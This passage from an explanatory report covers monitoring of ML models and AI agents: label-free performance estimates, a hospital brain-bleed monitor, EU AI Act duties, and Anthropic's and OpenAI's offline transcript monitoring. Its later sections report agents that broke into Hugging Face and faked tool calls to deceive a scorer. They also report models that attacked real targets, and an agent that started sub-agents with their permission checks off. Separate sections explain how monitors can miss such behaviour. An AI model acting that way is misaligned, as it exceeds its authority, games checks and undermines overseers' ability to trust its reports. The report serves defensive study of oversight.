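None of these methods could detect the recession in the lending example. The distribution of the inputs hasn't changed, so the distributions of the model's forecasts and confidence scores haven't either, and nor has anything calculated from them. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) concludes that identifying a concept shift inherently requires labels.

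Leest and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption is wrong. They estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which streaming subscribers will leave. The F1 score combines a model's precision and recall in a number from 0 to 1. In one scenario, the users became less active. In another, the researchers set the activity data to zero for a random half of the records to imitate a software fault. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

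| Scenario | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users become less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software loses activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption held. Importance weighting treated subscribers who falsely appeared inactive like the truly inactive ones in the old data, who were more likely to leave. When both changes occurred together, assuming that performance had not changed was more accurate than either method.

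Leest and colleagues therefore recommend recording faults in the data software directly. If the log shows that some share of records lost their activity data, engineers can delete the same data from old labelled records, run the model on them and measure how much its performance drops. They can also estimate how much performance each repair would recover, which helps them decide which fault to fix first. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two kinds of change generally improved the estimates. But the monitor can reproduce only the faults that engineers thought to record.

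Estimates of overall accuracy can also be much better than estimates of the measures that matter for rare conditions. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested MOVAL, a tool that adjusts several confidence scores separately for each class and combines them. They used three image-classification tasks with 197 shifts in the data. Most were artificial corruptions of small photographs, and seven were collections of skin-lesion images from other institutions.

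| Measure | Average error, best earlier method | Average error, MOVAL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 4.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Recall | 19.4 points | 15.8 points |
| Precision | 27.3 points | 24.1 points |

An error of 3 points in accuracy may be acceptable for an early warning, but an error of 16 points in recall could mean that a model estimated to find 90% of cancers finds only 74%. The average error in recall was smaller on the task with ten classes, at 9.5 points, but that is still too large for a hospital to rely on the estimate alone.

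Some kinds of change also have less predictable effects than others. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulated changes of scanner and patient group for chest X-ray models and compared the predicted changes in performance with real ones. The correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the strongest older method. Changes of patient group had smaller but more variable effects than changes of scanner, which made those effects harder to predict.

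Labeling a few new cases can check the assumptions. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method for gradual shifts, which follows the data from one period to the next and requests labels where its estimate is most uncertain. A simpler check is to have experts label a random sample each month. With 400 labels and an accuracy near 92%, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, whatever kind of drift has occurred. This works for scans, which a radiologist can reread immediately, but not for loans, where experts can't tell whether a borrower will default.

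There is little field evidence for most monitoring methods. Only 13% of the publications reviewed by Naveed and colleagues were evaluations in industrial settings, while 53% relied on laboratory experiments, simulations or similar methods. Nearly half of the publications described monitoring that did not need ground truth.

### A monitor for brain-bleed detection

In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), Fang, Cheuy and colleagues describe their Stanford team's monitor for a commercial tool that detects brain bleeds on CT scans. Hospitals usually can't inspect how such tools work internally, so the monitor needs nothing from the tool except its answers. It consists of five models, with different designs, that the team trained for the same task. Each model reads the scan independently, and the monitor counts how many agree with the commercial tool. The radiologist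 sees whether the level of agreement should increase, decrease or barely change confidence in the tool's answer.

The team tested the monitor on nearly 3,000 scans. When the tool reported a bleed, alerts about low agreement would have improved accuracy whether bleeds were common or rare. Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, reports an improvement of up to 38.57% but doesn't say whether this is relative or in percentage points. False alarms (alerts on correct answers) stayed below 1%.

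The alerts were less useful when the tool reported no bleed, because most of those answers were already correct. The researchers took 15% as a typical prevalence for hospital inpatients and 5% for outpatients. At those rates, 93% of negative answers were correct for inpatients and 98% for outpatients. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of wrong negative answers and 5% of correct ones. Among 1,000 negative answers for inpatients, it would flag 42 of the 70 errors and about 47 correct answers. Among 1,000 for outpatients, it would flag 12 of the 20 errors and 49 correct answers. Radiologists would then recheck about four correct outpatient answers for every error, and might start to ignore the alerts.

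These results show what the alerts could achieve if radiologists responded well to them, but they don't come from a trial of radiologists using the alerts. The monitor also worked less well for some sex, age and racial groups, probably because of gaps in its training data. Its own errors tended to involve very faint bleeds and features that look like bleeds, which radiologists also find difficult.

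The monitor warns the radiologist before the diagnosis is final, so it is a runtime monitor. A monthly audit that compares the tool's stored answers with final diagnoses is an offline monitor. The runtime warnings can help the patient being diagnosed and direct the radiologist's attention to the few scans that need it most. They require no labels once the five models are trained.

The audit can measure how often the tool was wrong, which agreement between models can't establish. It can find errors on which all six models agreed, provided the final diagnosis was right. It can also show whether the alerts were correct, and whether errors are concentrated at one hospital or began with a software update. But it may need several months of data. If a hospital does 1,000 scans in a month, with 5% of them showing a bleed, it sees about 50 bleeds that month. If the tool finds 45 of them, its true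 recall could plausibly be from 78% to 97%.

The hospital can also store the agreement levels and review them later. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* suggests using them to detect drift caused by new scanners or a changing patient population. A fall in average agreement would be a reason to start an audit early, but it would not prove that the tool had become worse, since the five models may have deteriorated instead.

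### Silent trials before live use

A hospital can measure much of this in a silent trial, running the tool in shadow mode before it affects any patient. Evaluators often use the first weeks to test the connection to the hospital's live data, for example whether scans arrive in the expected format and whether the tool receives the right patient's data. They then wait for the patients' outcomes and compare them with the tool's stored answers.

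The trial has to run until it includes enough of the rare cases. At 40 head scans a day and a prevalence of 5%, collecting 100 bleeds takes 50 days. If the tool finds 90 of them, the margin of error on its recall is still about 6 percentage points. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, the trial takes another month.

In a silent trial, staff don't act on the predictions, so patients the tool rates as high-risk receive the usual care and a good outcome can't be the result of the tool's warning. Evaluators can therefore measure false alarms more accurately than they could after launch. They can also try different alert thresholds on the stored predictions and calculate how many alerts each would produce per shift.

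The results give the hospital local labelled data for later monitoring, which it can use to calibrate confidence scores and to set a baseline for measuring drift. When the supplier releases an update, the hospital can run the new version silently on the same cases as the current one and compare their errors.

The trial can't show how staff will respond to the tool. Radiologists may ignore correct alerts or trust wrong ones, and the hospital can only learn this from live use or a study in which radiologists read scans with the tool. The hospital must also decide in advance what to do if the tool finds a bleed that everyone else missed. Someone outside the treating team can review urgent alerts and warn the doctors, but the evaluators then need to mark those cases, because the tool has influenced those patients' outcomes.

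### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats supervision during use and later monitoring as separate duties for high-risk systems.

| Duty | Articles | What the Act requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging | 12 and 19 | The system must record events automatically, and the provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | 14 | People must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it |
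| Post-market monitoring | 72 | The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still meets the requirements |

Human oversight is largely a live safeguard, because it lets a person reject an output or stop the system. An offline monitor fits best in post-market monitoring. Logging supports both human oversight and post-market monitoring.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set them to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

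Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to post-market monitoring in December 2025. It divides the work into continuous monitoring, with automatic alerts, and periodic monitoring, with regular manual assessments. Its example of continuous monitoring is an insulin pump whose software suddenly goes from about 45 predictions a minute to 3,640. The guide includes real-time alerts in post-market monitoring, so the legal category is broader than offline monitoring.

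The guide places error rates, accuracy and recall under periodic monitoring when the correct answers aren't available in real time, as is often the case. For example, a company that uses AI to recommend promotions can't tell whether a recommendation was right until the employee has worked in the new job for some time. AESIA also advises companies to keep the results of earlier assessments. A company that only checks each result against a 98% minimum would miss a decline in accuracy from 99.8% to 99.6% and then to 99.2%.

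For the promotion system, the guide suggests a control group of employees whom human experts assess without the AI. Comparing the two sets of decisions gives results sooner than waiting to see how employees perform, but it only measures agreement with the experts, who may be wrong or biased. The control group is also useful for retraining, because retraining the system only on employees it had selected would reinforce its original selection patterns.

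The six-month minimum for logs can be too short for this kind of monitoring. If a borrower defaults after 14 months and the lender has deleted the record of the prediction, nobody can compare the prediction with the outcome. Unless another law requires longer storage, a provider needs to keep the logs for as long as the outcome takes to arrive, plus the time needed to analyse it.

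## Reviewing the records of deployed AI agents

An AI agent's record rarely comes with a correct answer to check it against, whereas a hospital can eventually compare a prediction with the patient's diagnosis. An agent that edits code or manages computing jobs leaves a long transcript, and someone has to judge from it whether the agent did anything wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI, which use many agents inside their own companies, have other AI models read these transcripts first.

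### From transcript to escalation

A monitor model scores each transcript, or part of one, for suspicious behaviour. A second stage discards flags that look like false alarms. People read the remaining flagged transcripts, judge whether the behaviour is concerning, and escalate the cases that need a response. According to GovAI, the companies worry that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could use its access to sabotage research into AI risks.

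In April 2026, Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. Its August risk report gave detailed figures, which the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises. Two monitors read samples of the company's internal traffic:

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | 100% |
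| Other extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

About 50 agent runs a week remain after filtering, and researchers review these manually. A person sees a failure only if its run is sampled, flagged and kept after filtering, so each stage reduces the chance of discovering it.

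Offline review can also combine records that look harmless separately. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because a cyberattack may consist of many ordinary-looking requests. The company had caught several attacks from compromised accounts only by examining many requests together over time.

### Planted test transcripts

Anthropic and OpenAI estimate their monitors' recall with planted test transcripts, which GovAI calls synthetic attacks. In each one, an agent does something a misaligned model might attempt, such as sabotaging a safety experiment.

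GovAI's 2026 study examined what companies disclose about these tests. As far as its researchers knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring. They concluded that neither company had disclosed enough for outsiders to judge how well the whole process worked.

Anthropic reported how often its monitor flagged planted transcripts, but not how many of them reached a human reviewer. If a monitor flags 90 of 100 planted transcripts and the filter for innocent-looking flags discards 30 of those, reviewers see only 60. The discarded transcripts may also be the most important, because a skilled attacker would try to look innocent.

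OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is weak evidence of high recall, because employees are more likely to notice obvious failures, such as an agent deleting their files, than subtle ones. A monitor could catch all the obvious failures and still miss every case of subtle sabotage.

GovAI recommends that companies:

1. Report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
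2. Report the share of planted transcripts that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those that the reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make planted attacks resemble the real attacks they are meant to represent.

Anthropic's sampling rates mostly satisfy the first recommendation. The figure of 50 runs a week doesn't satisfy the second, because readers can't tell from it how many real failures the filter discarded.

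The third recommendation matters because people also dismiss correct flags. When Anthropic reviewed its training tasks, it found that staff had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated monitors' warnings as false positives, which kept flawed tasks in use for longer. A company could test its reviewers by mixing planted transcripts into their normal work without telling them. This would also measure how long detection takes.

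The fifth recommendation is probably the hardest to follow, since developers have few real attacks to copy. Developers can partly solve this by having an outsider look for weaknesses. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. By August, Anthropic had fixed some of them.

### Finding the decisions that matter

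Many problems in agent records are not attacks. An agent that analyses data may drop incomplete records, for example, which changes the population that the results describe. The choice may be reasonable, but the user would want to know about it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether monitors can find such decisions in software projects. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three tasks with 100 examples each:

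- **SpecGAP:** The researchers deleted several requirements from a project's documentation but left the code that implements them. The monitor has to identify what the code does that the documentation no longer specifies.
- **SilentSwap:** The researchers made five changes to the code that contradict the documentation but still pass the existing tests. The monitor has to find and explain them.
- **FeedbackTrace:** In a real coding session, the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor reads the transcript up to that point and has to identify the decision that the user should have checked.

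Only FeedbackTrace uses transcripts. In the other two tasks, the monitor examines the finished code.

Sun and colleagues also developed a method for organising the evidence before the monitor reads it. For a transcript, a program that uses no language model divides the record into small units, such as a tool call with its result, and labels each with its source. It then links each request to the agent's actions and response, and groups these by task. The monitor then judges the organised record and can cite the exact source of each finding.

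The table shows averages over the eight models tested, calculated from the published scores. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Identifying the decision: original material | Identifying the decision: organised evidence | Locating the evidence: original material | Locating the evidence: organised evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpecGAP | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
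| FeedbackTrace | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The evidence score for FeedbackTrace is the easiest to interpret. On average, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 51% of sessions when given the original transcript and in 56% when given organised evidence.

Organising the evidence helped monitors find the relevant passage more than it helped them explain it. In SilentSwap, the average score rose by 0.15 for locating the changed code but by only 0.03 for explaining the change. Differences between models were much larger. With the original code, Kimi K3 scored 0.69 for explaining the changes and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.13.

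The models did worse on longer records. Sun and colleagues divided the FeedbackTrace sessions into three groups by length and averaged the results of three models. The share of sessions in which the models cited the right evidence fell from 67% in the shortest group to 42% in the longest. Organised evidence raised the share in the longest group to about 53%.

Like OpenAI's comparison with employee reports, FeedbackTrace can't test whether a monitor finds decisions that users overlooked, because its correct answers come from users' objections. Two language models graded how well the monitors identified each decision, so those scores are less certain than the evidence scores.

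### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test whether the agents could exploit known software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed the agents' records over six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

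They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, that included the agents' chains of thought. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from an unsanctioned message board that the agents had created in a shared software repository. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on the board and about 700 joined the attack.

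To reconstruct these events, Wijk and colleagues had to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them. A monitor that scores each transcript separately could miss this kind of coordination. One commenter discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the online forum LessWrong worried that coordination would become hard to recognise even when the monitoring system sends the right alerts.

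**Motive.** The records suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had reported that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. But within hours of creating the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. They believed, however, that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating.

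They were wrong, because OpenAI had not implemented that check. The test also encouraged cheating. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assignment. They joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group, and because they tended to help other agents.

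Wijk and colleagues estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They did this by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the action that had produced each one. Some records were missing because the agents' computing environments had reset and erased recent history.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, also contained faked tool calls, in which the recorded command was not the one that ran. The agents said they aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones.

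The way OpenAI selected transcripts also mattered for estimating how many agents joined the attack. It first provided about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later provided 1,196 that contained any reference to the message board. The second set was better for this estimate because it could include agents that used the board but did not take part in the attack.

**Unreliable analysis.** The investigators could not read this much text, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These agents missed a large amount of data in one draft figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. When one agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as an innocent one, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

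GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. The finding that hundreds of agents took part is probably reliable because it rests on many messages and transcripts. Descriptions of individual agents' intentions are less certain.

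**Time to discovery.** Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The agents began the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, and it cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI collected the message-board data on 20 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), one of the main findings of OpenAI's own report was that the company did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

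OpenAI limited the outside investigation to seven questions and to events up to 13 July, although its agents compromised more of the company's systems after that date. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Forum commenters objected to these limits and to OpenAI's right to remove non-public information from the published account. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

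### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic took longer to find all the relevant records in its investigation of the four break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. It didn't discover the January break-in until August, when staff collecting material for METR found a group of transcripts that the July search had missed.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those in a second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

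In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from their own statements. After more analysis, it attributed their behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task.

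The evidence was strongest for Claude Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious software package. The researchers showed each tool result from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding transcript. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from different points. In reruns that began just before the model committed to the harmful plan, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, much as before. It abandoned its original route only after an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet. Its belief that it was in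 a simulation therefore doesn't fully explain why it continued.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The researchers tested this by changing what the model saw just before the attack:

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
| --- | --- |
| None | 69% |
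| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a difference, but clearer evidence that the company was real made almost none. Developers who knew only that the model had attacked a real company might have tried to fix the wrong problem.

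Reruns can also show that good behaviour was partly luck. An internal research model ended its attack once it realised that its target was real. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it usually continued the attack. The January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, worried Anthropic less. That model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to stop, but a faulty setup prevented it from stopping. It tried seven more times.

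Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, but could not establish what the model believed. Its answers to follow-up questions depended on the wording. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as private. Tools for reading the model's internal computations gave only weak evidence, and Anthropic found no single cause in training. The reruns are also limited because a model that starts in the middle of an attack may simply continue it.

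Such experiments require access to the model as well as the transcript. OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident from research use, so Wijk and colleagues could not rerun it.

### Replaying the incidents through a monitor

Developers can test a monitor on real incidents, which avoids having to guess what an attack would look like. Anthropic ran part of its offline monitoring pipeline on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack. It also flagged the internal model's incident, but probably only because that model had identified the harm in what it wrote.

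The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, since it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated and therefore permitted. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

In OpenAI's training experiment, the chain of thought helped the monitor because the agent openly described its cheating. Mythos 5 instead wrote justifications for its actions. A developer could run the monitor on each record twice, with and without the reasoning, and review the cases where the scores differ sharply. This would cost more and probably produce more false alarms.

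### When the record is missing

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes two failures that show the value of keeping records. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting turned off the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests for about 50,000 contractors who help train Anthropic's models, along with the log of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic still had transcripts, so it later ran a newer classifier on them. Excluding deliberate tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

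In the other case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

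## How much an offline monitor covers

The agent that deleted those computing jobs was outside Anthropic's monitoring altogether. Other gaps in coverage are harder to notice because the monitor runs normally and reads every record it receives.

In this invented example, a bank uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions and issue small refunds, and an offline monitor reads every stored transcript. How much the monitor covers depends on the answers to five separate questions.

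| Question | Covered | Not covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much of the activity does the bank record? | Web chats, 60% of conversations | Phone calls |
| Which phases of the life cycle? | Use after launch | The pilot, and tests of each update |
| Which signals? | The messages | The refunds themselves, and the agent's reasoning |
| Which kinds of failure? | Rudeness and leaked account numbers | Wrong advice |
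| Over what span of time? | Each conversation by itself, for 30 days | Patterns across conversations or months |

If 60% of serious failures happen in web chats, 40% of those leave a sign in the messages, and the monitor's instructions cover half of the failures that leave a sign, the monitor can catch at most 12% of serious failures (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5). The bank could still truthfully report that it reviews every record. The monitor would also miss a customer who gets a refund every month with the same false story, because each conversation looks ordinary on its own.

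### Gaps in a real system

The Anthropic monitor that reads some internal traffic in full sees only the model's output, so it can't check whether a user approved an action unless that output mentions the approval. The other monitor also sees the input but samples much less traffic. Even so, roughly half of the tokens from agent software reach it at some point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. This is probably because an agent resends the earlier conversation to the model with each new call, so one sampled call can include everything that came before it.

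According to the same blog post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. The main cause was a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents acted against real targets on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. A monitor that sampled 0.2% of whole runs would have about a 2% chance of picking at least one of those ten.

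Sampling single calls works better for long runs. If an agent makes 1,000 calls, a monitor that samples 0.2% of them has an 86% chance of reading at least one. The monitor must also recognise the problem in the calls it reads. In Anthropic's replays, the monitor flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only 1% of Claude Mythos 5's. At those rates, if detections were independent across calls, the sampling monitor would flag at least one of the 1,000 calls in 63% of attacks like Opus 4.7's and in 2% of attacks like Mythos 5's.

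Anthropic's monitoring had also concentrated on its own staff's use of agents. The company later acknowledged that it had largely missed the evaluation phase of the life cycle, especially evaluations in outside partners' environments, where the four break-ins happened. By the end of August, it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. Some evaluators also check the records of their own tests. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes AI tools that this US government centre, part of NIST, uses to find and fix cheating in its evaluations.

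Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain the evidence a monitor needs. Anthropic's monitor probably caught the internal research model's break-in only because the model described the harm, and Anthropic suggests that the rest of the transcript may not have made the harm clear. Without that description, a reviewer might have needed logs from the systems the model attacked.

That monitor was mainly meant to detect catastrophic sabotage. After the incidents, Anthropic added another offline classifier, with instructions aimed at behaviour like that in the break-ins. This widens coverage, but only to a kind of failure the company already knew about.

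An offline monitor can only connect events that fall within the period its records cover. With 30 days of records, it can't link a harmless-looking change to a program in January with a second change in March that turns the first into a security hole. Some of Anthropic's customers have arranged for the company to keep none of their data, so an offline monitor has nothing to read. Storing their data for 30 days would improve coverage but reduce their privacy.

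Operators can also mistake an absence of flags for an absence of failures. While the biology classifiers for Anthropic's contractors were off, the system recorded no flags in 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a later search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, most of them from deliberate tests.

### The pipeline formula

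A failure within the monitor's scope still has to pass through several steps before anyone acts on it. The chance that it passes all of them is a product:

P(acted on) = P(recorded) × P(flagged | recorded) × P(kept | flagged) × P(escalated | kept)

P(kept | flagged), for example, is the share of flagged failures that later filters keep. With illustrative values of 0.99, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the product is about 0.50. About half of all failures therefore lead to no response, although no single step loses more than 30% of the failures that reach it.

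If the monitor reads only a sample, the formula needs another factor, which is the chance that the sample includes the failure. Anthropic samples high-impact tool calls at 25%, so for a failure that is visible in only one such call, the result would fall from 0.50 to about 0.12.

The formula also helps a company decide what to improve. In the example, perfect logging would raise the result by only half a percentage point, while increasing the share that people escalate from 0.70 to 0.85 would bring it to 0.61. Human review can also be a bottleneck during development. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to judge every flagged task. The company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults and reinstated those only after fixing them.

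Each share is measured on the failures that the previous step passed on, because those are no longer typical of all failures. Suppose that 50 of 100 recorded failures are blatant and 50 are subtle, and that the monitor, the filter and the human reviewers each pass on 95% of the blatant ones and 40% of the subtle ones. If the company tests each step separately on the original 100, each passes on 67.5%, and multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of about 31 failures passed on by all three. The true number is about 46, because most of the failures that the monitor passes on are blatant, and the later steps pass on most of those.

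About 43 of those 46 failures are blatant. Only 3 of the 50 subtle failures get through, which is probably the more important number if the company is worried about sabotage.

Testing the filter and the monitor separately can also make the pipeline look better than it is, if the filter tends to discard the kinds of failure that the monitor is best at flagging. A company can avoid both errors by following planted transcripts through the whole pipeline, as GovAI recommends, and it should count each kind of failure separately.

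An average is especially misleading if the component can influence which step its failures reach. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions simple ways to disable the company's monitoring but describes them only in an unredacted version. If a system records 99% of activity, an accidental failure has a 99% chance of being recorded, but nothing an agent deliberately does in the other 1% will be.

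### Ten failures in a million records

High recall is of little use if reviewers can't find the real failures among the false alarms. Suppose a million records contain ten real failures, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags nine of the failures and about 10,000 harmless records, so only about one flag in 1,100 is real. At five minutes per flag, one person would need about 21 working weeks to check them.

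A second automated stage can reduce the number of flags that people read. If this stage keeps 90% of the real failures, which is the assumption in the table, 8.1 of them remain on average.

| False flags the second stage discards | False flags left | Share of remaining flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 99% | 100 | 7.5% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 45% |

The second stage therefore has to discard about 99.9% of the false flags if nearly half the records reviewers see are to be real failures. This is hard because the 10,000 false flags are the harmless records that the monitor scored as most suspicious, so running the same monitor on them again would remove few of them. The second stage needs different information, such as whether the user had approved the action, or a stronger model that would cost too much to run on all one million records. The second stage also lowers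 overall recall from 90% to 81%.

Anthropic's wider search for break-ins looked for much rarer events. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, while the four incidents consisted of only seven runs, or one for about every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. To leave people no more than 100 false alarms to read, the second stage could wrongly keep only about one flagged transcript in 92,000.

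The search found all four known incidents again, which is only weak evidence of high recall, because a search with 47% recall would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than unknown ones.

### What a clean sample proves

Reviewers can look for missed failures by reading a random sample of all records, including those that the monitor did not flag. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. When a share *p* of records contains a failure, the chance that *n* random records contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

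*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 3,000 randomly chosen records contain no failure, the rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, a clean sample of that size would occur less than one time in twenty.

However, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures in a million records. A sample of 3,000 would have only a 3% chance of including any of the ten failures in the earlier example. To lower the limit to ten in a million, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 records without finding a failure.

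The records also have to be independent. If the 3,000 records are steps from only 30 agent runs, and a failure usually affects a whole run, the sample is closer to 30 records than to 3,000. The limit is then about 10% of runs.

The most serious problem is that the rule assumes reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only a share *r* of failures, the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *r*)

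If reviewers would recognise 20% of sabotage, 3,000 clean records put an upper limit of 0.5% on how often it happens. If they would recognise only 1%, the rate at which Anthropic's monitor flagged Mythos 5's actions, the limit is 10%. If they can't recognise some kind of sabotage at all, a clean sample sets no limit on how often that kind happens, however many records they read. Planted transcripts can help estimate the recognition rate, *r*, but only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.

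### Reading the suspicious records first

Reviewers can find more failures by concentrating on suspicious records. Suppose they can read 3,000 of the million records, and they choose 2,000 at random from the 10,009 that the monitor flagged and 1,000 at random from the rest. They have an 87% chance of reading at least one real failure among the flagged records, compared with a 3% chance in a random sample of 3,000 from all the records.

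But the reviewers can no longer apply the sample's failure rate directly to the million records. Suppose they find two failures, both among the flagged records. Scaling up two in 3,000 would give about 670 failures in the million, which is far too many because the sample consists mostly of suspicious records. The reviewers have to weight each failure by the number of records it represents. They read about one in five flagged records, so the two failures represent about ten.

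The other 1,000 records contained no failures, which limits the failure rate among unflagged records to about 0.3%. The monitor could still have missed nearly 3,000 failures. The best estimate for the whole million is about ten, but the sample can't rule out a number hundreds of times larger. A random sample of 3,000 with no failures would have lowered the limit on missed failures to 1,000. A team that wants to find failures and also estimate the most it could have missed has to divide its reading between the two purposes.

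The same weighting applies when a company samples different kinds of traffic at different rates. A failure found in traffic that Anthropic samples at 25% represents about four failures, while one found in traffic sampled at 0.2% represents about 500. Comparing the raw number of findings in each kind of traffic would therefore be misleading, although an estimate from a single finding is very rough.

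User complaints are also a targeted sample. Reviewers can use them to find problems, but usually can't calculate a failure rate from them because they don't know what share of failures leads to a complaint.

### NIST's six categories

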